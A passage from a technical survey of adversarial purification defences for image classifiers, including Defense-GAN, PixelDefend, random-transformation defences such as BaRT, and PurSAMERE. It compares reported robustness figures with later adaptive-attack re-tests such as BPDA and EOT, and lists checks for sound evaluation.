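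### Cleaning with feedback loops

A reported result can show signs of masking even when the attack was meant to have full knowledge of the defence. *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Yuan and He, 2020) describes a purifier that first converts the image into frequency components and sets the small ones to zero, since natural images concentrate most of their content in a few large components. A cleaning network then rebuilds the image and takes its own output as input, usually for three or four rounds. Another network merges the successive versions.

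Yuan and He gave the attacker access to all the rounds. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps as the standard setting, they report these figures:

| Attack | Accuracy with the purifier |
|---|---|
| None | 91.65% |
| FGSM, full knowledge | 88.51% |
| PGD, full knowledge | 88.61% |
| BPDA, full knowledge | 85.77% |
| FGSM, transferred from another classifier | 79.09% |
| PGD, transferred from another classifier | 82.78% |

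The last two attackers had the least knowledge but reduced accuracy the most. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most about 79%, and the full-knowledge attacks evidently failed to find adversarial images that exist. PGD also did no better than a single FGSM step.

The feedback loop made a large difference under BPDA. Without it, accuracy was 19.37% under BPDA and 78.46% under PGD. Yuan and He conclude that repeated cleaning removes the remaining perturbation. The loop may also have made BPDA's approximate gradient less accurate. Testing the full system on attacks built against the version without feedback would help to separate the two explanations, but Yuan and He report no such test.

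### Defences that optimise at test time

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on every input. Seven change the image and two change the classifier's internal values. The table compares the earlier CIFAR-10 figures with those from the re-test. The attack budget is 8/255, except for the method that corrects layer outputs, where it is 2/255.

| What the defence does | Earlier figure | Re-test | Classifier alone | Computing time |
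|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes outputs for altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Corrects layer outputs by reconstruction | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Takes one step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Adds noise, then denoises in steps | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Lowers a detector's suspicion | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Moves features to stable points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
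| Restores agreement between image views | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Attacks all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

The 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, for which the designers had reported 50%. Every figure fell, and where the classifier was already robust through adversarial training, the added procedure never helped and in four cases made things worse. The largest real gain was 33.7 percentage points, for stepwise denoising in front of an ordinary classifier, but a good adversarially trained classifier does much better with a fraction of the computation.

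Some of the earlier figures were too high because AutoAttack returns the original image by default when it fails. An evaluator who attacks a robust classifier alone and transfers the resulting images to the defended system is therefore testing mostly clean images. For the defence that moves features to stable points, accuracy was 60.9% under such a transfer, but 52.2% when the evaluator kept the strongest perturbation for every image, whether or not it had fooled the classifier alone.

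The earlier test of the stepwise denoiser used BPDA, with the identity function standing in for the denoiser in the backward pass, although the denoiser's steps were differentiable. Exact gradients, averaged over 200 random runs at each attack step, reduced its accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%. The last defence in the table failed because raising the classifier's confidence in its first answer flattens the loss without moving the decision boundary. Accuracy under RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, was exactly the same with and without this defence.

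### Checks on an evaluation

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists several signs that an attack is failing where a better one would succeed, and Croce and colleagues add checks for defences with iterative steps. A sound evaluation should meet at least these conditions:

- Success rises with the budget and reaches 100% when the budget is large enough. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes.
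- Attacks with many steps do at least as well as attacks with one.
- Full-knowledge attacks do at least as well as transferred ones.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds no adversarial images where the gradient attack found none.
- The evaluator compares the defended system with the bare classifier under several attacks, including one that uses only labels.
- An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. Averaging each attack separately and reporting the lowest average can hide failures on different images.

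Meeting these conditions does not prove robustness, since all the attacks may miss the same weakness. Failing one is more informative. Yuan and He's results fail the second and third conditions, and failing the third alone means the true accuracy is well below their headline figure.

Searches found no published full-knowledge test of Kupeev and Nitzany's attractor classifiers. The most similar defence that has been re-tested is the one in the table that moves features to stable points. It passes the classifier's internal features through a differential equation designed so that nearby features flow to the same resting point, much as repeated passes carry nearby images to an attractor. Croce and colleagues attacked it only with images built against the underlying classifier, and these removed the reported gain. Accuracy was 52.2% with the stable points and 53.9% without them, or 58.2% and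 59.1% for an L2 budget of 0.5. The result shows that stable resting points need not make a classifier more robust, but it does not settle how an attractor classifier would do, because this defence works on features and stores no training images.

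## Defense-GAN and other searches for a nearby generated image

The encoder is a weak point of an autoencoder defence, because an attacker can follow its gradient to an image that it encodes badly. Defense-GAN has no encoder and instead uses an image generator, searching for the generated image closest to the input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, argued that this search would also make gradient attacks difficult. Later attacks got around the search, partly because even a perfect search would not have been a sufficient defence.

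### Searching for a code

The generator G turns a code z, a short list of random numbers, into an image. It learns in a contest with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, an arrangement called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Training uses only clean images. Defense-GAN then classifies an image x in four steps:

1. Draw R random codes.
2. From each code, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance to the input: zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇‖G(zₜ) − x‖², where η is the step size.
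3. Keep the code z* whose image is closest to x.
4. Give G(z*) to the classifier.

An autoencoder's output also comes from the decoder, so it is a generated image, but the encoder computes the code in a single pass and may not find the best one. In the toy case with pixels a, b and c, the attacker exploited the encoder's accidental weight on c. The generated image (h, 0.5, 0.5) closest to (a, b, c) always has h = a, so changing c would not affect the result of a perfect search. With the same attack budget of 0.1, all ten images would keep their correct labels, compared with one in ten for the autoencoder.

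A perfect search also differs from repeated passes. Searching again from G(z*) returns G(z*), so every generated image is a fixed point. None is an attractor, because the search's Jacobian has eigenvalue 1 along the surface of generated images and 0 across it. The search therefore removes a perturbation that points away from the surface but keeps one along it. However, the image does not drift towards a stored prototype, because every search step compares the result with the original input.

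### Results on digits and clothing

Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with L = 200 and R = 10. Under three full-knowledge attacks on MNIST, accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9% with Defense-GAN and between 2.1% and 19.1% with MagNet. They also tested against a weaker attacker, who trained a substitute classifier on 150 images plus synthetic ones labelled by the target. The table gives one classifier's results under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

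| Test | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| Full-knowledge attack, no defence | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| Full-knowledge attack, Defense-GAN | 98.8% | 87.9% |
| Attack from first substitute, Defense-GAN | 93.1% | 58.6% |
| Attack from second substitute, Defense-GAN | 91.4% | 47.9% |

In the original results, attackers with less knowledge did better than those with more, by up to 40 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. An attacker has to differentiate through all L steps of the search to follow the exact gradient, which Samangouei and colleagues counted as an advantage of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points to another sign. Carlini and Wagner's attack had no limit on distortion in these tests, yet it caused at most 30% misclassification on the most vulnerable model and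 under 5% on the strongest.

The numbers of steps and starts matter a great deal even without an attack. The next table shows MNIST results for a classifier trained on reconstructed digits and attacked with FGSM images made using a substitute model.

| Steps L | Starts R | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
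| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

With a single start, the search often gets stuck at a poor match, and the classifier mislabels about three in ten clean digits. More starts improve the results in both columns. More steps keep improving the results on clean images, but beyond about 400 steps the generator also begins to reproduce parts of the perturbation, so some of the protection comes from stopping early.

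Reconstructing an image with L = 200 and R = 10 took about 0.68 seconds on one graphics card, and the time grew roughly in proportion to L. Increasing R added less time because the starts can run in parallel. At these settings, an attack that runs the defence 1,000 times would need about 11 minutes per image. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that such delays do not make a defence more robust, even if an attack takes ten times as long.

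The generator must also be able to closely match every clean image. This was already difficult on Fashion-MNIST. At L = 200, an unchanged classifier, trained on the original pictures, reached only 83.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 91.5% for one trained on reconstructions. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a badly trained GAN reduces accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Their experiments included small photographs of faces, sorted into two classes, but not CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are much more varied. *Obfuscated Gradients* tested the defence on MNIST because nobody had shown it to work on CIFAR-10.

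### Adversarial images that the generator can produce

Defense-GAN can fail because its search stops short of the closest generated image. A better search fixes that problem, but the classifier may still misclassify the closest image.

A small change to the toy case shows the second. Suppose the classifier has learned to draw its boundary at a = 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5. An attacker moves the class A image (0.65, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.5, 0.5). The new image is still a natural image of class A, so a perfect search returns it unchanged, but the classifier labels it B.

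To find such images on MNIST, *Obfuscated Gradients* describes an attack that searches over codes instead of pixels:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier gets the image wrong. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish. After 50,000 steps per image, the attack had succeeded on every image. The mean distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier alone. These figures are L2 lengths divided by the 784 pixels, so the actual lengths are about 2.1 and 1.5. Even a perfect search would have made the attacker's change only about 1.4 times as long.

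The attack did not work on the real Defense-GAN because the imperfect search moved these images to slightly different ones, which the classifier often got right. A second attack used BPDA, with the identity as a stand-in for the search, and reduced accuracy to 55% with distortions of up to 0.0051. That is a length of about 4, or 36 brightness steps in every pixel if spread evenly. This is a large change, though less than half the length that FGSM can reach with ε = 0.3.

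### An attack that allows for an imperfect search

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed most of this gap in a 2019 revision of their paper. They also searched over codes, but required the generated image to fool the classifier after small random changes:

maximise over z the average of loss(G(z) + σu), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here u is a random direction of length 1 and σ sets the size of the change. Averaging over 100 directions at each step leads to an image surrounded by other misclassified images, so it matters little if the search returns a neighbour. With σ = 0.5, the attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the MNIST test set to 3% when the defence used 20,000 steps and 20 starts. The original setting of 200 steps and 10 starts gives results that vary more from run to run. For this setting, Jalal and colleagues tried six larger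 values of σ for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%.

The drop from 55% to about 3% came entirely from a better attack at the same budget. A hundred times more search steps made no useful difference to the defence. However, the budget is large, and these results do not show how Defense-GAN would perform against perturbations of length 1.5, which Jalal and colleagues used in other MNIST experiments.

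Their paper also describes a more general attack, which chooses both images freely. It looks for two codes z and z′ whose images are close together but receive very different outputs:

maximise loss(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

where C is the classifier. The limit follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the defence rejects every input that is more than η from its reconstruction. A clean image and its attacked version are at most ε apart, and each is at most η from its own reconstruction, so the two reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart. If no pair within this distance received different labels, no attack could change the label of an accepted image, however badly the search performed. Proving this would require solving the maximisation exactly, which gradient methods cannot guarantee. A pair that the attack does find need not resemble any real image.

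On a face classifier, 93% of the pairs were within the distance limit, equivalent to about four brightness steps per entry, and 57% of those pairs received different labels. None of them fooled the complete defence, again because its search was imperfect.

Jalal and colleagues then used such pairs to train a classifier that works without a purifier. Alternating between the pairs and ordinary adversarial training gave 96.26% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with an L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 89.93% for Mądry and colleagues' method. At a budget of 2.5, accuracy was still 95.21%, while the older method fell to 76.09%. Such a small drop needs checking with other attacks, since PGD may have stalled.

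### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) searches for a more probable image close to the input, without requiring a generator to produce it from a code. It uses PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole image. Attacked images usually had a much lower probability than clean ones, even when the change was barely visible.

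Finding the most probable image within a given distance is too hard to do exactly, so PixelDefend goes through the pixels in order and sets each one to the most probable value within a fixed range of the original, 16 brightness steps either way on CIFAR-10. The resulting images were more probable than the attacked ones but less probable than clean images, so this search is also incomplete. Song and colleagues note that too wide a range would turn every input into the same most probable image, as repeated passes do when there is only one attractor.

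On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and raised accuracy under the strongest attack on the classifier alone from 0% to 46% at 8/255. Song and colleagues also tried a full-knowledge attack through all the steps, but the gradients vanished, and after ten hours its 100 images were still identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that adversarial images for the complete system are hard to find, but BPDA later reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

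*PixelDefend* reported 70% accuracy under attack when its defence was combined with an adversarially trained classifier. In the re-test in *Obfuscated Gradients*, PixelDefend added nothing to the robustness of a classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method.

### Training the autoencoder and classifier together

The classifier can misclassify a projection because it and the generator are trained separately. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an autoencoder whose encoder turns the image into a code z. The decoder rebuilds the image from z, and a small classifier predicts the class from the same code. If their outputs are consistent, an attack that makes the classifier label a 4 as a 9 should also make the decoder output a 9. The reconstruction would then differ visibly from the input, which gives the purifier an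 error to correct.

They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder returns a normal distribution of codes instead of a single code. Training maximises

F(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x), p(z))

plus a reward for correct classification. The first term is high when the decoder reproduces x well from codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the standard normal distribution p(z). When the system is in use, it changes the image itself to increase F:

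uₜ₊₁ = Π(uₜ + α · sign(∇F(x + uₜ)))

where u is the purifying change and Π keeps it within its own budget. This is PGD working for the defender. On CIFAR-10, the method took 32 steps from each of 16 random starts within 8/255, and kept the result with the best score. Kalaria and colleagues' stepwise method similarly lowers the reconstruction error, but with a separately trained classifier.

The accompanying theorem compares the system with an ideal classifier whose label for x stays correct under every change of size up to τ. Let κ be the reconstruction error of the clean image. If the attack and the purifying change are each no larger than (τ − κ)/2, and the purified image has a reconstruction error of at most κ, the system gives the correct label. The reason is that the final reconstruction can be no further from x than

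(τ − κ)/2 + (τ − κ)/2 + κ = τ

so the ideal classifier would label it correctly, and the theorem assumes that the real classifier agrees with the ideal one on every decoded image.

The result depends mainly on that assumption, which rules out images that a generator can produce but a classifier gets wrong, such as those the code search found for Defense-GAN. Joint training encourages agreement but cannot guarantee it for every code. The reconstruction condition is also strict under the L∞ norm, because the worst-reconstructed pixel alone determines κ. Yang and colleagues give 85/255 as a change that does not affect how people read MNIST digits. With τ set to that value, even perfect reconstruction would protect only against changes of up to 42.5/255, which is less than the 50/255 used in their MNIST tests.

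So the experiments have to be judged on their own. In the table, the attack budget is 8/255 and the last two columns give accuracy with purification. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and the face classifier distinguishes two classes.

| Images and classifier | Clean, no purification | Clean, purified | AutoAttack on classifier alone | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.82% | 85.12% | 63.16% | 57.15% |
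| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.35% | 85.14% | 63.73% | 60.52% |
| SVHN, ordinary training | 95.27% | 86.29% | 73.47% | 64.70% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 72.37% | 42.96% | 26.13% | 16.87% |
| Faces, ordinary training | 97.78% | 96.81% | 93.91% | 74.02% |

With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, purifying by reconstruction error alone left 43.02% accuracy under BPDA with a variational autoencoder, compared with 0.70% with an ordinary one. The method did badly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many training images per class. Yang and colleagues put the method's computing time at about 102 times that of the classifier alone.

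Whether 57.15% is close to the true robust accuracy depends on how strong the adaptive attacks were. Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that fools the classifier while keeping F high, but it was weaker than BPDA. But BPDA missed adversarial images for at least 14% of the test set in one of their MNIST experiments. When the purifier used only the reconstruction error, accuracy was 68.03% under BPDA and 53.81% under AutoAttack on the classifier alone, at the same budget.

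Exact gradients would not have helped the attack, because each purifying step uses only the sign of a gradient, and the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Automatic differentiation therefore treats purification as adding a constant to the image, which gives the same result as BPDA's identity approximation except at pixels clipped to black or white. A stronger attack could replace the sign with a smooth function or use the classifier's gradients at intermediate images, as Croce and colleagues did against another test-time defence. The adversarially trained classifier alone reaches 58.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding purification raises the reported figure by less than two percentage points. That gain is too small to rely on, because the attack on the defended system may have been weaker.

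### Later searches

Other researchers have tried to make the search faster or the generator better. *PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses a variational autoencoder to project the image onto a separate manifold for each class and keeps the closest result. This is about 130 times faster than Defense-GAN, but it reintroduces an encoder that an attacker can differentiate through. *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (Serez, Cristani and colleagues, 2024) uses existing generators with several codes, some controlling the overall image and others its fine detail.

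*Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) applies Defense-GAN's search to a newer generator that turns noise into an image in one step, and compares images by structure as well as pixel values. The paper argues that the search is hard to attack using gradients, because the perturbation does not directly influence the code. But the search is for a code whose image matches the perturbed one, so the perturbation does affect which code is found. Jalal and colleagues' attack on Defense-GAN also did not need a gradient through the search.

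Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, search near the input for an image x with a low expected reconstruction error:

R(x) = (1/σ²) · average of ‖x − D(x + noise)‖²

where D is a denoiser and σ the standard deviation of the noise. They show that, under certain conditions, the result approaches a local peak of the density of natural images as σ shrinks. Following the density gradient alone could end at a saddle, or at a false peak caused by errors in the trained network. To avoid false peaks, the search prefers images whose neighbours also have a low error.

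They also fix the noise in advance and reveal it to the attacker, because earlier purifiers lost much of their accuracy when attackers knew the random draws. They report large gains over earlier methods in this setting. With fixed noise, the evaluator doesn't need to average over many runs, but the attacker still needs a useful gradient through the search, so gradient masking remains possible.

BPDA's success against all these methods depends on the choice of stand-in. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers and finds that BPDA with the identity works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which change clean images little, and much less well against diffusion models, which change them more. It is probably also weak against a search that replaces the whole image with a generated one, which may be why BPDA left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy when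 an attack through the generator left 3%.

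## Random transformations under attacks that average over them

Some purifiers apply a random change to each image, such as a shift, a rotation or added noise, before or during the cleaning. Even an attacker who knows the whole design cannot predict the change, so a perturbation built for one change may fail under another. But the attacker can average over many random changes to build a perturbation that works on average. In published tests, randomness by itself has added little protection against such attacks, though it has often made weaker attacks fail, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

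### Averaging the gradient

The standard method is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let t_θ be the random change with settings θ, and let C be the classifier together with any autoencoder in front of it. The attack looks for a single perturbation that works on average:

maximise over allowed δ the average over θ of L(C(t_θ(x + δ)), y)

At each PGD step, the attacker draws k settings and follows the averaged gradient

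g = (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(C(t_θⱼ(x)), y)

If the draws are independent and single gradients scatter around the true value with standard deviation s, the average has variance s²/k and standard deviation s/√k. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1 and s is 5. PGD uses only the sign, so what matters is how often the sign is right:

| Draws k | Noise in the average | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
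| 1 | 5 | 58% |
| 25 | 1 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% |

Even one draw per step can be enough. Over 100 small steps, the pixel moves the right way about 58 times and the wrong way 42 times, a net gain of 16 steps. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that averaging over steps in this way often works in practice. They rotated ImageNet photographs by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. At 8/255, 50 steps with one draw each and ten steps with five draws each both fooled the classifier on every image. They also repeated earlier EOT attacks on five published random defences, using only one draw per step. The success rates were still between 96.1% and 100%, and the attacks used no more gradient computations than before, usually far fewer.

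EOT helped when there was more randomness. Against strong Gaussian noise, a targeted attack using 1,000 gradients succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw at each.

### One prediction or many

A random defence can use a single random prediction or combine many. In the toy case with pixels a, b and c, the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel before the autoencoder pass. The full-knowledge attack turned (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.7, 0.5, 0.4), with a score of −0.1. Noise with mean zero does not change the average score, so a defence that averages many draws still wrongly predicts B. A defence that uses a single draw classifies the attacked image correctly about 26% of the time, but only by chance, and it misclassifies the clean image about 3% of the time.

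*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should target the average prediction, which does not depend on chance. Attackers typically estimate it from 10 to 30 random draws. With too few, they may count a chance misclassification as a success, or miss adversarial images because the gradient is too noisy. An evaluator can check for the second problem by adding draws and attack steps. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack has not converged.

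### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarge each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, place it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fill the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns and requires no retraining of the classifier. One ImageNet classifier still correctly classified 97.3% of the clean images it had classified correctly before.

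The tests covered three kinds of attacker: one that ignored the defence, one that prepared for a single pattern, and one that prepared for 21 patterns at once. The table gives the accuracy of the same classifier with the defence in place.

| Attack | Defence ignored | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| FGSM, ten brightness steps | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |

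FGSM, normally the weakest of these attacks, did the most damage because it uses its whole perturbation budget. The other two leave the image close to the decision boundary, where almost any change can move it back across. In one test, the image could take only four positions, one pixel apart. DeepFool was used to build images that would be misclassified in three of them, and the classifier still got 97.2% right in the fourth. The high accuracy figures therefore mostly show that the attacks were fragile, as in the test of MagNet's randomly chosen autoencoders.

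With an adversarially trained classifier, the defence came second in the competition that Liao and colleagues' denoiser won. Xie and colleagues thought that attacking all the patterns was computationally impossible, but they differ only by small shifts and changes of scale, so an attacker can learn about most of them from a sample. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% at about 8/255, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier failed on all ten random draws. That attack used 30,000 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues later succeeded with 200, fewer than one for every 60 patterns.

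### The barrage of random transforms

If small shifts are too alike, a designer can try more varied transformations. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak defences into one called BaRT. It applies a random set of transformations in random order, each with random settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists the types of transformation, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. According to NVIDIA, whose graphics cards ran the experiments, up to 25 transformations gave 57.1% accuracy under attack, 24 times as much as earlier defences. This is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest scores. The comparison implies that the earlier defences had only about 2.4%.

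The original tests used EOT with up to 40 draws. They also required gradients through steps such as JPEG compression, so Raff and colleagues trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used it for BPDA. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT, since the original code was not public, and compared different gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 40 EOT steps.

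| Gradient used by the attack | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-ins | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity as stand-in | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever available | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The networks trained to imitate the transformations did worse than ignoring the transformations in the backward pass. One reason is that each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels, so the networks cannot imitate a crop that moves the image a long way. Their errors also build up when several transformations are applied in sequence. Averaging over more draws would not have solved this, because it removes random errors but leaves systematic ones.

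Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They used only transformations with usable gradients and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The defence averages the class probabilities over many draws, which worked better than a majority vote. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under standard EOT and 6.3% under a stronger attack.

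The stronger attack makes three changes. First, it averages the logits over random draws and then maximises the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one, whereas standard EOT averages the losses of separate draws. This makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Second, it gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. Third, it adds momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes alone reduced it to 51%. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its effect levelled off.

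| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Stronger attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

AutoAttack did badly because its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. Against a random defence, that misclassification may come from a single random draw, and the same image is often classified correctly on the next one. Accuracy on Imagenette was still 77.3% even when one misclassification at any point counted as a failure.

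On CIFAR-10, the random transformations provided some robustness, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without randomness reached 45.3% in the same comparison. Combining the two gave 41.3%. On Imagenette, the combination reached only 8.7%, probably because the 50-step attack used in training was too weak to produce useful examples.

### Training the classifier to tolerate the changes

Strong transformations make the classifier mislabel clean images too, so designers usually train it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If a classifier gave an image the same label under every random change, it would label images as if the defence were absent, and the same adversarial images would fool it.

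Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs consisting of a single number. Class A is normally distributed around 1 and class B around −1, both with standard deviation 1. The classifier labels positive numbers A. The defence adds random noise with mean 1, which shifts the inputs and spreads them out. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary to match the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the effect of the spread. The table gives results for noise with standard deviation 1 and an attack budget of 0.5. The third column shows the measure Gao and colleagues use, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column shows robust accuracy in the usual sense, as a share of all inputs.

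| System | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random noise | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The noise seems to help in the third column only because it already makes the classifier get many vulnerable inputs wrong without an attack. Measured over all inputs, robust accuracy is never higher with the defence than without it.

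The theorem does not cover image classifiers, but experiments on Imagenette showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, while the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Averaging over different views of an image can still help a little without any randomness. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues averaged a classifier's scores over the original image and a fixed set of flipped and shifted copies. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 2.04 percentage points across seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. For an ordinary classifier and a perturbation budget of 2/255, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 29.8%. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation,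 because the gradients are exact and accuracy fell to 0.01% at 64/255 in a follow-up test. A perturbation that works on one view may not work as well on its mirror image, so the attacker has to compromise between views.

Unlike in Gao and colleagues' tests, the gain depended on training with the same kinds of transformation. Blurring, which the classifier had not seen in training, lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 points. The two results are compatible because averaging can still give a small gain after training has removed the much larger protection that randomness appeared to give.

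### A random choice among trainable front ends

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, studied a case where randomness hid another weakness. They put a denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial images, for at most one pass through the training data and with a very small learning rate. Like an autoencoder, the denoiser maps an image to another image, and its output stays close to its input. Every step in it is differentiable, yet the gradients through it turned out to be nearly useless.

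Their random ensemble contains three such systems and randomly selects one for each prediction or gradient computation. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at an attack budget of 8/255, for classifiers adversarially trained at a smaller budget of 2/255.

| Attack | One system | Random ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
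| Square Attack added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Because the front end hardly changes an image, the adaptive attacker builds adversarial images against the classifier alone and submits them to the whole system.

The ensemble's random choice of network defeated Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Each query may go to a different network, so a rise in the loss may come from the choice of network rather than from the change. The random choice added no protection against the gradient attacks, which the front end had already defeated on the single system. The adaptive attack was almost as effective as before.

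Random choice does not always hinder AutoAttack. In another test, Boytsov and colleagues combined three classifiers of different designs without front ends. Ordinary PGD left 64% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 29%, about the average for the three classifiers when attacked separately. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes from other cases that defences rarely gain from adding randomness if they do not use it in a principled way.

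### PurSAMERE

By contrast, Hoang and colleagues fix all the random draws in PurSAMERE, which searches for a nearby image with a low expected reconstruction error. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, four earlier random purifiers kept only 5.0% to 39.2% accuracy when attackers knew the draws. This test is harsher than normal use for a purifier that makes new draws each time, but PurSAMERE's result does not depend on keeping the draws secret. Fixed draws also make its accuracy repeatable.

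The search goes through 232 noise levels, from strong to weak. At each level it estimates the reconstruction error from four noisy copies, takes a short step that increases the error, computes the gradient there and uses that gradient for the step that reduces the error. Purifying one image therefore takes 1,856 gradient computations through the denoiser. The classifier also trains on purified images. For attacks at 8/255, the table shows the effect of the search radius, which is the largest change the purifier may make to an image, measured in the L2 norm.

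| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Unaware attack | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

With the largest radius and 200 attack steps, accuracy on 1,000 images was 67.9%, and the average over L∞, L2 and L1 attacks was 66.2%.

These figures are high for a purifier, but all the full-knowledge attacks approximated the search with the identity function. As with BaRT, the error in this approximation may be systematic, so taking ten times as many steps in the same wrong direction may not reveal much. An attack that used gradients at intermediate images or through a shortened search would be a better test. Until someone runs such an attack, 69.1% is an upper limit, and it is too early to conclude that removing randomness made the purifier more robust.

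### Repeated passes with random augmentation

The same considerations apply to a randomised attractor classifier, which augments an image at random, passes it repeatedly through an autoencoder and classifies the average of many end images. There appears to be no published EOT attack on such a system, so the following is inferred from the tests above.

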